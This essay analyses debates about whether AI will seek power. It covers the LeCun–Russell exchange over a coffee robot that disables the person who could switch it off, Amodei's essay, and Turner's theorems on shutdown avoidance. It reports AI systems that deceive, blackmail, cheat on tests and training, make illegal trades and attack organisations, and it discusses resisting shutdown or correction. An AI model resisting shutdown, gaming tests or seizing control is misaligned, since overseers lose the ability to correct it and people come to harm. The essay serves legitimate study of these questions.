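LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that people worry about AI seeking power because power helps with almost any ultimate goal. He wrote that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown "unless we do something special to counteract this".

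Stuart Russell supported him with an example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the reward is 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves her alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button. It would do the same if the chance were one in a million. Russell emphasized that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

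LeCun already knew the argument and summarized it accurately: a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead, so it will develop self-preservation as a subgoal. He thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He and Russell therefore agreed that a machine could have a reason to protect itself without an instinct for it.

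Zador doubted that switching off the person would be the robot's best plan, because in the real world people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that his claim covered only the model as he defined it. Zador then compared the killer robot to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, which is a solution but not a natural one.

They were defending different claims, and both had a point. Russell's model proves that a reason to resist shutdown can arise without anyone putting it there, but it doesn't show how often that reason would outweigh the risks in practice. Russell had gone further in an interview with Vanity Fair, where he said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. A machine whose goal is to be switched off is an exception.

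Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could just put a force field around its off switch. This didn't reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. They were no longer arguing about power as an end, but they still disagreed about which kinds of power over people were dangerous. Zador was worried about machines that kill people, while Russell was also worried about machines that people can't overrule.

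### Whether anyone would leave out the brakes

LeCun listed five protections against a dangerous machine:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, its reason to protect itself disappears, and people can turn it off.
- Designers would include safeguards in the objective of any superintelligent machine.
- They would also have a way to add new terms to the objective to prevent bad behavior they hadn't foreseen.
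- Even the most intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine designed only to neutralize the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

He compared the warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that this is true but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. He accepted the warning on the no-effort reading but denied that it describes the machines people will build.

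Safeguards in the objective can work in the coffee example. If the robot loses 0.5 for switching off the person, pressing the button is worth only 0.5, so it leaves her alone. But suppose it can also lock the kitchen door so she can't reach the switch, and nobody thought to penalize that. Locking the door is worth 1, so the robot does it. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such exceptions to list in an objective. He also thought people had strong incentives to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

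Finishing the task also gives only limited protection, because the robot could keep checking that the coffee had arrived, just as Bostrom's AI could keep checking its single paperclip. Designers could avoid this by giving the robot a goal that ends when a sensor detects the cup. But a robot that runs the whole office would never finish its work.

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. Russell answered that people were doing it all the time. He said the standard method in AI was to choose a fixed objective, such as getting people to click on social media posts, and build a machine to maximize it. He thought people could not work out the right objective in advance, so they needed to change the method.

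LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. The case supports both views. They disagreed about whether people could still make such a correction if the system were far more capable.

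LeCun thought correcting machines would be much easier than correcting people, because designers can change a machine's objective directly. But a robot that has a reason to stop people from switching it off may also have a reason to stop them from changing its objective. Bostrom had included keeping one's final goals unchanged in his list of convergent goals. LeCun ended by suggesting that he and Russell might disagree about the risk of producing powerful machines whose objectives were "(somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental convergence could explain how that would happen, but only for machines capable of resisting. LeCun could reply that people would notice and fix the problem while the machines were still weak.

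Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, worried that as AI systems became more powerful, people would have less time to react and mistakes would do more damage. LeCun suggested that if AI systems could defeat people's attempts to set their objectives, people could use similarly powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He had in mind a method that trains one network to produce something, such as images, and another to judge the results. Bengio warned that such judges tend to be biased, and that if the judge never changes, the other network learns to produce only one kind of output. He thought this called for more research but didn't prove that the idea would fail.

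LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell's counterexample was climate change, which he blamed on fossil-fuel companies created to make profits, not to endanger humanity. LeCun had already weakened his claim by writing that society sometimes fails to correct powerful institutions, which he considered a more immediate existential threat than AI.

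If we replace "by default" and "seek power" with what the two men meant, as Chalmers's method recommends, the sentence "AI will seek power by default" becomes three claims:

| Claim | LeCun | Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence alone makes a machine want to dominate others. | Rejects it | Does not assert it |
| A capable machine with a fixed objective and no safeguards can have a reason to stop people from switching it off. | Accepts it, but thinks it irrelevant | Accepts it |
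| People may build machines powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that they fail to correct in time. | Thinks the risk is not high | Thinks the risk justifies changing how people build AI |

The article attacked the claim about intelligence alone, but the real disagreement was about whether people would build such machines and fail to correct them. Bengio suggested that the two sides might also disagree about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Neither side had given that figure. If Bengio was right, they could have agreed on the probabilities and still disagreed about what to do.

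In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorem about keeping options open, wrote that confusion "hangs thick in the air". He argued that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best plan, or that an agent will learn to seek power. In the Alignment Forum version of the review, he also doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. His criticism is mostly fair, although Zador came close to the right question when he doubted that killing people would often be the best plan.

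Another of LeCun's arguments was more convincing in 2019 than it is now. He wrote that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, and that trained systems could not spontaneously depart from the behavior they had learned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a plan that nobody had given them, outside any simulation. In the AISI incident that month, testers had also left out a safeguard, an instruction to leave real people alone. That wasn't stupid, but it shows how people can omit a simple safeguard because earlier systems seemed to behave well without it. Both incidents led to investigations and neither was a catastrophe, so they don't show that LeCun was wrong to expect people to correct such mistakes.

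### Amodei and the single narrow goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, faced a similar accusation after he published a long essay on January 26, 2026, about the dangers of AI. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the view that AI systems can't do anything dangerous unprompted because companies train them to do what people ask. He replies that AI systems have already deceived people, cheated and blackmailed fictional employees in tests. He also says that AI companies use similar training methods, so their systems may all fail in the same way. This is a reason to doubt LeCun's idea of using some machines to restrain others.

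The other position is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. As Amodei roughly reconstructs the argument, companies currently train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the model develops either an inherent tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to seek power as a means. On this argument, the model then does the same in the real world, gaining power over people at their expense.

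Amodei names nobody who holds this position. Ngo's proposal about training environments is similar, but he presented it as a prediction and gave reasons it might fail. The argument Amodei describes also differs from Bostrom's, which is about possible goals, not what training teaches.

Amodei objects that the argument rests on many hidden assumptions, including that AI models are "necessarily monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it as clean consequentialists, choosing actions only by their results. He says Anthropic's research shows that models are far more complicated. They pick up many humanlike motivations and *personas* (characters a model can adopt) from the text they learn to predict. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas, and can also teach a model how to do a task instead of leaving it to work out the means itself.

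In one of Amodei's examples, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat during training but put it in environments where it could. Claude cheated and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei suggests that it had come to see itself as a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its training environments. If Amodei's explanation is right, the model was playing a character, not calculating how to achieve a single goal. But that wouldn't show how a much more capable system would behave.

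Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called Amodei's description of the hidden assumption a "clear strawmanning" of people more worried than he is. Mowshowitz quoted a reply from Yudkowsky, who said he had talked about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky wrote that the number of things it wants "bears zero relevance to anything", and that the results would be the same if it wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things.

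Yudkowsky gave an example in which an AI values each paperclip at 2, each staple at 3 and each giant mechanical clock at 1,000. Suppose, with invented weights, that a paperclip uses 1 gram of metal, a staple a tenth of a gram and a clock a metric ton. A gram of metal is then worth 2 as a paperclip, 30 as staples and 0.001 as part of a clock, so the AI makes only staples. If extra staples eventually become less valuable to the AI, it may switch to paperclips and then clocks, but it always has a use for more metal.

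Amodei did attack a straw man on the number of goals, because nobody in this exchange had claimed that an AI must have only one. People had used single goals as illustrations, and readers had misunderstood these before. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer*, many people thought the example was about an AI told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky later said he had meant an AI given some other goal. He and Soares expect an AI built with current methods to have a huge number of strange preferences.

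One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, however, called the accusation false. The commenter argued that a consequentialist AI with a hundred simple desires would still turn almost everything into whichever product remained valuable longest, so its behavior would be just as monomaniacal as Amodei described. The commenter thought Amodei's main mistake was calling this a hidden assumption when other people had argued for it carefully. Another commenter also had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaint.

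The commenter is right that Yudkowsky's reply deals only with the word "single". In the staple example, the AI always seeks more metal because it adds up the value of its products and considers nothing else. If it also subtracted 1,000 for every gram it took without permission, it would use only metal it was entitled to use. Amodei's more important objection is that training may teach a system how to act as well as what to achieve. Giving a consequentialist more goals can't answer that objection.

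In response to this objection, Mowshowitz argues that power would still appeal to a system that cares about virtue or follows moral rules, though he accepts that it might pursue power only within its rules. But such an AI might do no more than rent computers that nobody else needs. His stronger argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over" its psychological complexity and act as though it were choosing the best plan. He thinks the same happens to people who become sufficiently advanced in a field.

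### An incentive that does not drive behavior

Readers also disagreed about whether Amodei denied that power is useful. One thought he had dismissed a well-established fact about economics, games and biology. Another pointed out that Amodei had said the argument was about "high-level incentives", which suggests he accepts the incentives exist. On this reading, he denies only that they must become the strongest influence on what an AI does. Thorstad makes the same distinction with his example of robbing a bank.

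The second reader imagined an AI that writes software. It might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a program. But if training has shaped it to write code, rather than to maximize the probability that the code exists, it will think about the code. The reader added that human experts often work this way, recognizing what to do from long practice instead of calculating the consequences of every option. Putting people on the Moon, however, required a lot of calculation of that kind.

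This is a good reply to Mowshowitz's comparison with experts, because someone can be very good at a task without considering every possible way to succeed at it. A chess master may play nearly perfectly without ever considering whether to bribe the referee. The first reader had already argued that even if one developer built a powerful AI that didn't seek power, another could build a still more powerful one that did, probably with less effort. That may be true, but a prediction about competition between developers doesn't show that the training Amodei describes will produce an AI that seeks power.

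### What Amodei rejects and what he accepts

Amodei thinks AI could be dangerous for other reasons. An AI might rebel because it had learned from science fiction that AIs rebel, or it might decide that it was in a video game and had to defeat every other player. He says these wouldn't be power-seeking exactly, but he also suggests that an AI might simply have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being evil masterminds more than anything they might achieve by it. Such an AI would want power as an end in itself, a possibility Zador and LeCun had dismissed as science fiction in 2019.

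A second accusation against Amodei concerns the word "inevitably". In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira interviews Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one segment is titled "The 'Inevitability' Strawman". Stewart also complains, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that Amodei doesn't specify which critics he is answering, and this omission makes the accusation hard to prove. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no standard argument to respond to", which partly excuses such vagueness, though Amodei could still have named a book or an essay.

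Some people do use the language of inevitability that Amodei objects to. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, but it has no "probably". Mowshowitz himself writes that it is "completely inevitable as a default" that some AIs will become misaligned in dangerous ways. He adds that if this doesn't happen, it will be because people acted wisely and prevented it, so he is using "default" to mean what happens if nobody makes that effort. Amodei rejects the claim that "something will go wrong by default", but he is discussing a world where companies are already working on the problem, so both statements could be true.

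Without the disputed phrases, the claim Amodei attacks is that training will certainly produce AIs that realize that control over people would help them and then take control. Mowshowitz claims that some AIs will become dangerous unless people act wisely. Amodei himself claims that training might produce an AI that takes control from people, but that nobody can show from theory alone that this is likely. A person could accept both Mowshowitz's claim and Amodei's.

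They still disagree about how likely people are to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, while Mowshowitz thinks we are about to take a path that will probably kill everyone. They differ partly because Mowshowitz expects more capable AIs to act increasingly like consequentialists, and Amodei is fairly optimistic that training a model's character will keep working in new situations. Researchers could test this by giving successive models tasks where breaking a rule would clearly produce a better result, and checking whether more capable models break it more often.

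## When those who warn are accused of shifting or misreading claims

Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of arguing unfairly. One complaint is that they make a strong claim and defend it with evidence for a weaker one. Another is that when someone argues AI is turning out well, they answer a less plausible claim than the one that person made.

### A theorem about shutdown

Thorstad makes the complaint about weak evidence against Turner and colleagues, whom he accuses of "premise shifting". The case for catastrophe needs a reason to think that AI agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In his view, the theorem about keeping options open most naturally supports a different claim, that an agent already pursuing such a goal would resist being switched off. This would be a good answer to the objection that people could always switch the agent off, but it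 doesn't explain why an agent would have such a goal.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. An agent that wants to keep its options open might take every resource it can, partly to stop people from using those resources to interfere with it. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent could also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

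Alternatively, one could say that the theorem already shows agents seeking power, in the sense that they move to positions with more options. An agent has more power in this sense whenever it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power too. Thorstad notes that this kind of power-seeking matches none of the three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes.

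Thorstad's reconstruction is narrower than the theorem, which also covers agents with harmless goals. A robot that resists shutdown because it likes visiting the garden has overruled its operator, even though its interest in the garden threatens nobody. Avoiding shutdown can therefore be a small way of taking control from people, as well as a way to protect a larger takeover. Thorstad's main point still holds, because the theorem doesn't show how such a robot would permanently disempower humanity.

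Turner and colleagues do not claim to have found such a route. They introduce the step to gathering resources at others' expense with "we conjecture", and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

One sentence just before the conjecture has no such label: "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." (An average-optimal agent earns the highest possible average reward in the long run.) In the two-room example, shutdown is a state that the agent enters or avoids, and no one is trying to shut it down. To conclude anything about stopping people, we have to add an operator and a way for the agent to thwart her without lasting harm to itself. The robot that chose among the kitchen, the garden and the garage was much less likely to stay on once it lost value by resisting shutdown.

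Thorstad quotes the paper's conjecture in full, including the word "conjecture", and objects that it comes without an extended argument. Anyone defending the paper by blaming readers who dropped its qualifiers would therefore need to cite a different reader.

The two sides in this dispute wanted the theorem for different purposes, and neither changed the meaning of a word halfway through an argument. Turner and colleagues were responding to people who thought that fears of power-seeking came from treating machines as if they were human, and they cite Zador and LeCun's article as an example. To answer them, it is enough to show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any humanlike instinct. Thorstad asks whether the same result can support a premise about catastrophe, and it can't do so alone. "Premise shifting" is a fair name for an argument that rests such a premise on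 the theorem alone, but too harsh for Turner and colleagues' paper, which marks the largest gap as a conjecture.

Without "by default" or "power-seeking", the sentence in dispute becomes three sentences:

- *Proved*: for most ways of rearranging the rewards, the plan with the highest long-run average reward avoids the state in which the agent is off.
- *Conjectured*: the best plans for agents that care about the distant future tend to gather resources at the expense of others.
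- *Needed for the catastrophe*: AI systems are likely to take so much control from people that humanity never gets it back.

### Turner's second thoughts

Alex Turner had corrected himself once before the 2021 paper. In the title of an earlier post, he had described seeking power as "provably" instrumentally convergent. The researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy then pointed out a problem with his interpretation of the theorem, and he admitted in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that it "wasn't as suggestive as I thought".

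The problem was that the theorem was somewhat circular. It linked the contribution a set of possible futures made to an agent's power with the likelihood that those futures would be best for the agent. But Turner had used that likelihood to calculate the contribution, so nobody could learn much from the theorem without already knowing the likelihood.

He knew of no errors in the proofs and said he would soften the language of the earlier post. A December 2020 rewrite replaced "provably" with "often" in the title. Shah became a coauthor of the 2021 paper, which proves that gaining power can be a detour, as trade school was for the student whose favorite career required college.

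In an online discussion, a critic raised a more basic objection to Turner's work, questioning whether to study optimal agents at all. The critic argued that perfect behavior in a world like ours is too complex to help predict what any real agent will do. An ideal human brain, for instance, might be born knowing an enormous amount, but that isn't relevant to how people behave. The critic also knew almost nothing about perfect play in StarCraft, yet was confident that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the game, would not take over the world. Turner compared his model to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that later work can make more realistic. The critic replied that assuming optimal behavior was a less realistic simplification, like also giving the cow infinite weight.

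Turner later added a note saying that the critic had been "very right" and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He still thought the theorems were interesting as results about the goals inside an agent, but not as results about the rewards used to train it.

Suppose a robot earns a point in training for each cup of coffee it delivers. The theorem, read as a result about rewards, describes a robot that collects as many points as possible. The real robot may only have learned a habit of going to the coffee machine when someone calls. If it has learned to want coffee delivered and plans well, the theorem might apply to that goal. But we would have to study its training to find out whether it has any such goal.

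In 2024, Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which rejects the idea that training with rewards produces systems that try to maximize reward. He blames that idea for the thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about power-seeking, and he jokes in a footnote that he is an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them. He argues that in the methods developers use, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network. He suspects that fewer people would worry about AIs chasing reward if the field had chosen a more neutral word for it. If he is right, people have read an everyday meaning into the technical term "reward", as they have with "power".

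Turner disputes the prediction that companies could keep enlarging their networks, train them on text, add a little human feedback, and end up with a system that schemes against them. Early in the post, he says he is not arguing that alignment is easy or discussing AIs that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. He worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. When a reader asked about rewarding a powerful AI for results over a very long training run, until it learned to pursue goals in many kinds of situations, Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", though it wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to doom by default.

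Turner's exclusion covers many of the models that companies now train to act as agents. Someone who quotes the title of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* to rebut a warning about those models has overlooked that exclusion, which Turner stated plainly.

Turner makes his own accusation of shifting claims. He writes that people really did once fear that scale alone would bring disaster, and that they shouldn't pretend they always knew the danger was in training for agency. That pretense would be a motte-and-bailey retreat. But Turner doesn't name anyone who made it, and the charge doesn't fit Cotra, whose 2022 scenario already included training with rewards on many kinds of task.

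Turner is more specific about Evan Hubinger, who says his counting arguments were always about the settings of a network and not the functions it could compute. Turner doesn't believe this is possible, because Hubinger agrees that nobody understands those settings well enough to make the argument work. That doesn't follow, because a person can mean to count something without knowing how. The argument is then incomplete, but its meaning hasn't changed.

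Turner changed his mind and explained why, which isn't equivocation either. The 2021 theorem still holds. His reassessment removes a reason to expect trained systems to seek power, but it isn't evidence that they won't.

### Which effort an optimist was counting on

In November 2025, an alignment researcher argued online that AI systems were already learning to do what their developers intend, and called this "alignment by default". The default he had in mind still involved work, because he assumed that companies would keep training models on human writing, correcting them with feedback and using each model to help supervise the next. He also wanted people to keep doing "all the obvious things" and to watch for signs of trouble. He thought these methods would probably be enough, which would free some researchers to work on other problems, such as animal suffering. He was fairly convinced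 but not certain, and asked for counterevidence.

Some of his own evidence came from experiments. In one, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information after its colleagues pressured it. The researchers could bring the rate of this behavior close to 0 or 100 percent by strongly discouraging or encouraging it in the instructions. He concluded that the model had been trying to work out what people wanted. In another, researchers built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, trained the model against it, and reduced its rate of lying from 25 to 5 percent. He also observed that models admit to many kinds of bad behavior in their written reasoning, but he had seen none plan to take over the world.

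To extend this to future systems, he argued that each generation will be only a little smarter than the one before, so a well-behaved model could supervise the training of its successor, and so on. If each handover had, say, a 95 percent chance of preserving good behavior, the chance of ten in a row succeeding would be only about 60 percent. He accepted that the process might be unstable, but he expected a well-meaning model to try to make its successor better than itself. If it succeeded, errors would shrink from one generation to the next instead of accumulating.

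### Which claim the replies answered

Many readers answered the claim the researcher had made. Some denied that current models do what people want. One had asked a chatbot for quotations from a scanned document and was sure it had invented them, then invented more when asked for real ones. When the researcher tried the same request, the chatbot gave him a short quotation that was in the document, but it had found the words elsewhere and didn't tell him at first that it couldn't read the scan. Readers disagreed about whether this was lying or a mistake. Another reader cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, even when told to say that they were impossible.

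These objections are fair, because the models had already received the kinds of training he was counting on. The failures are evidence that the training had not fully worked, but not of a drive toward power, since a chatbot gains no control over anyone by making up a quotation.

Other readers doubted that good behavior would last. One compared AI systems to a chess program, which predictably steers toward good endgames, but only once it is strong enough to recognize them. The researcher replied that models had already read about instrumental convergence, so if it appealed to them, they would probably mention it in their reasoning. The reader thought a system could act on the advantage without ever thinking of it as instrumental convergence.

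A different reader proposed a harder test. Could a company use today's alignment methods and their likely successors to build an AI that stops everyone else from building human-level AI until 2125, otherwise interferes with the world as little as possible, and then deletes itself? The researcher thought it could, with about a 5 percent chance of failure. Another fairly optimistic reader put the chance of success below 50 percent, but considered this much harder than the task developers will face. The test is useful for judging whether roughly today's level of effort by developers would still work on a far more powerful system.

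Some replies answered a claim the researcher hadn't made. One reader correctly pointed out that learning about human values from text doesn't make a model act on them, and that companies also have to give it a character and shape it with feedback. The researcher had already included that work. Others warned that malicious people could retrain a model, or that every company would have to adopt the same methods. Those are reasons to worry about the future, but they don't show that a careful company would fail to make its own model do what the company intends.

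Two readers avoided the confusion by saying what they meant by "default." One defined it as hundreds of very smart people working day and night on existing techniques, and gave alignment about a 40 percent chance on that basis. The other thought it wildly unrealistic to expect alignment from training on text alone, but optimistic, though not wildly so, to expect it if companies continued on their current path.

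The complaint that people misread this optimist is therefore correct about a few of the replies described here, but wrong about most of them. In the clearest misreading, a reader overlooked a condition he had stated. The mistake was easy to make because his phrase "alignment by default" sounds like alignment that nobody has to work for.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

"Alignment" caused at least as much confusion as "by default". One commenter complained that people were equivocating between its meanings. It can mean that a chatbot has a pleasant character and follows instructions, or that a superintelligent system has values so close to ours that it would leave humanity in charge of most of the future. The commenter thought current methods might produce something in between, which he called "weak alignment" and compared to the way people are aligned with each other, since most people wouldn't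 kill a stranger but also wouldn't give a stranger their house. Such systems might spare humanity from extinction but still leave it permanently without power, which Bales would call disenfranchisement.

The optimist himself used "aligned" in two senses. His thesis was about systems that do what their developers intend, but he also called Claude 3 Opus "very strongly aligned" because it resists attempts to make it harmful. One reader objected that a model that resists its developers is not following their intentions, however good its reasons. Another pointed out that a truly moral AI would refuse to fill the internet with junk, so companies have a commercial reason not to build one.

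This matters for his argument about successive generations. If each model teaches the next to obey, people are safe only as long as those giving the orders are decent. If itoffers lessons in being good instead, people may be unable to correct a model that is mistaken about what is good. He later named both goodness and willingness to accept correction as targets, but a developer still has to decide which comes first when they conflict. Here one person did shift between meanings within an argument, so the accusation of equivocation is fair.

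Without "alignment" or "by default", his claim is that if companies keep using roughly today's methods and have each model help train the next, more capable models will continue to do what their developers intend. His readers disputed three separate statements:

| Statement | Did he assert it? |
|---|---|
| Today's models mostly do what their developers intend. | Yes |
| Much more capable models, trained in similar ways, will do so too. | Yes, as probable |
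| Training on human writing is enough, without further work. | No |

In September 2026, a reader remarked that the argument had not aged well. The reader gave no reasons, but may well have been thinking of the two incidents that July. In both, trained agents acted against real organizations in ways nobody had asked for, which is evidence against the first statement. The incidents provide less evidence about the second, because the agents seem to have been trying to pass their tests rather than escape human control.

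Another reader agreed that newer models misbehave less in tests, but pointed out that nobody can yet compare this improvement with the growth in what models can do. If models misbehaved half as often but did three times as much damage each time, the expected damage would rise by 50 percent.
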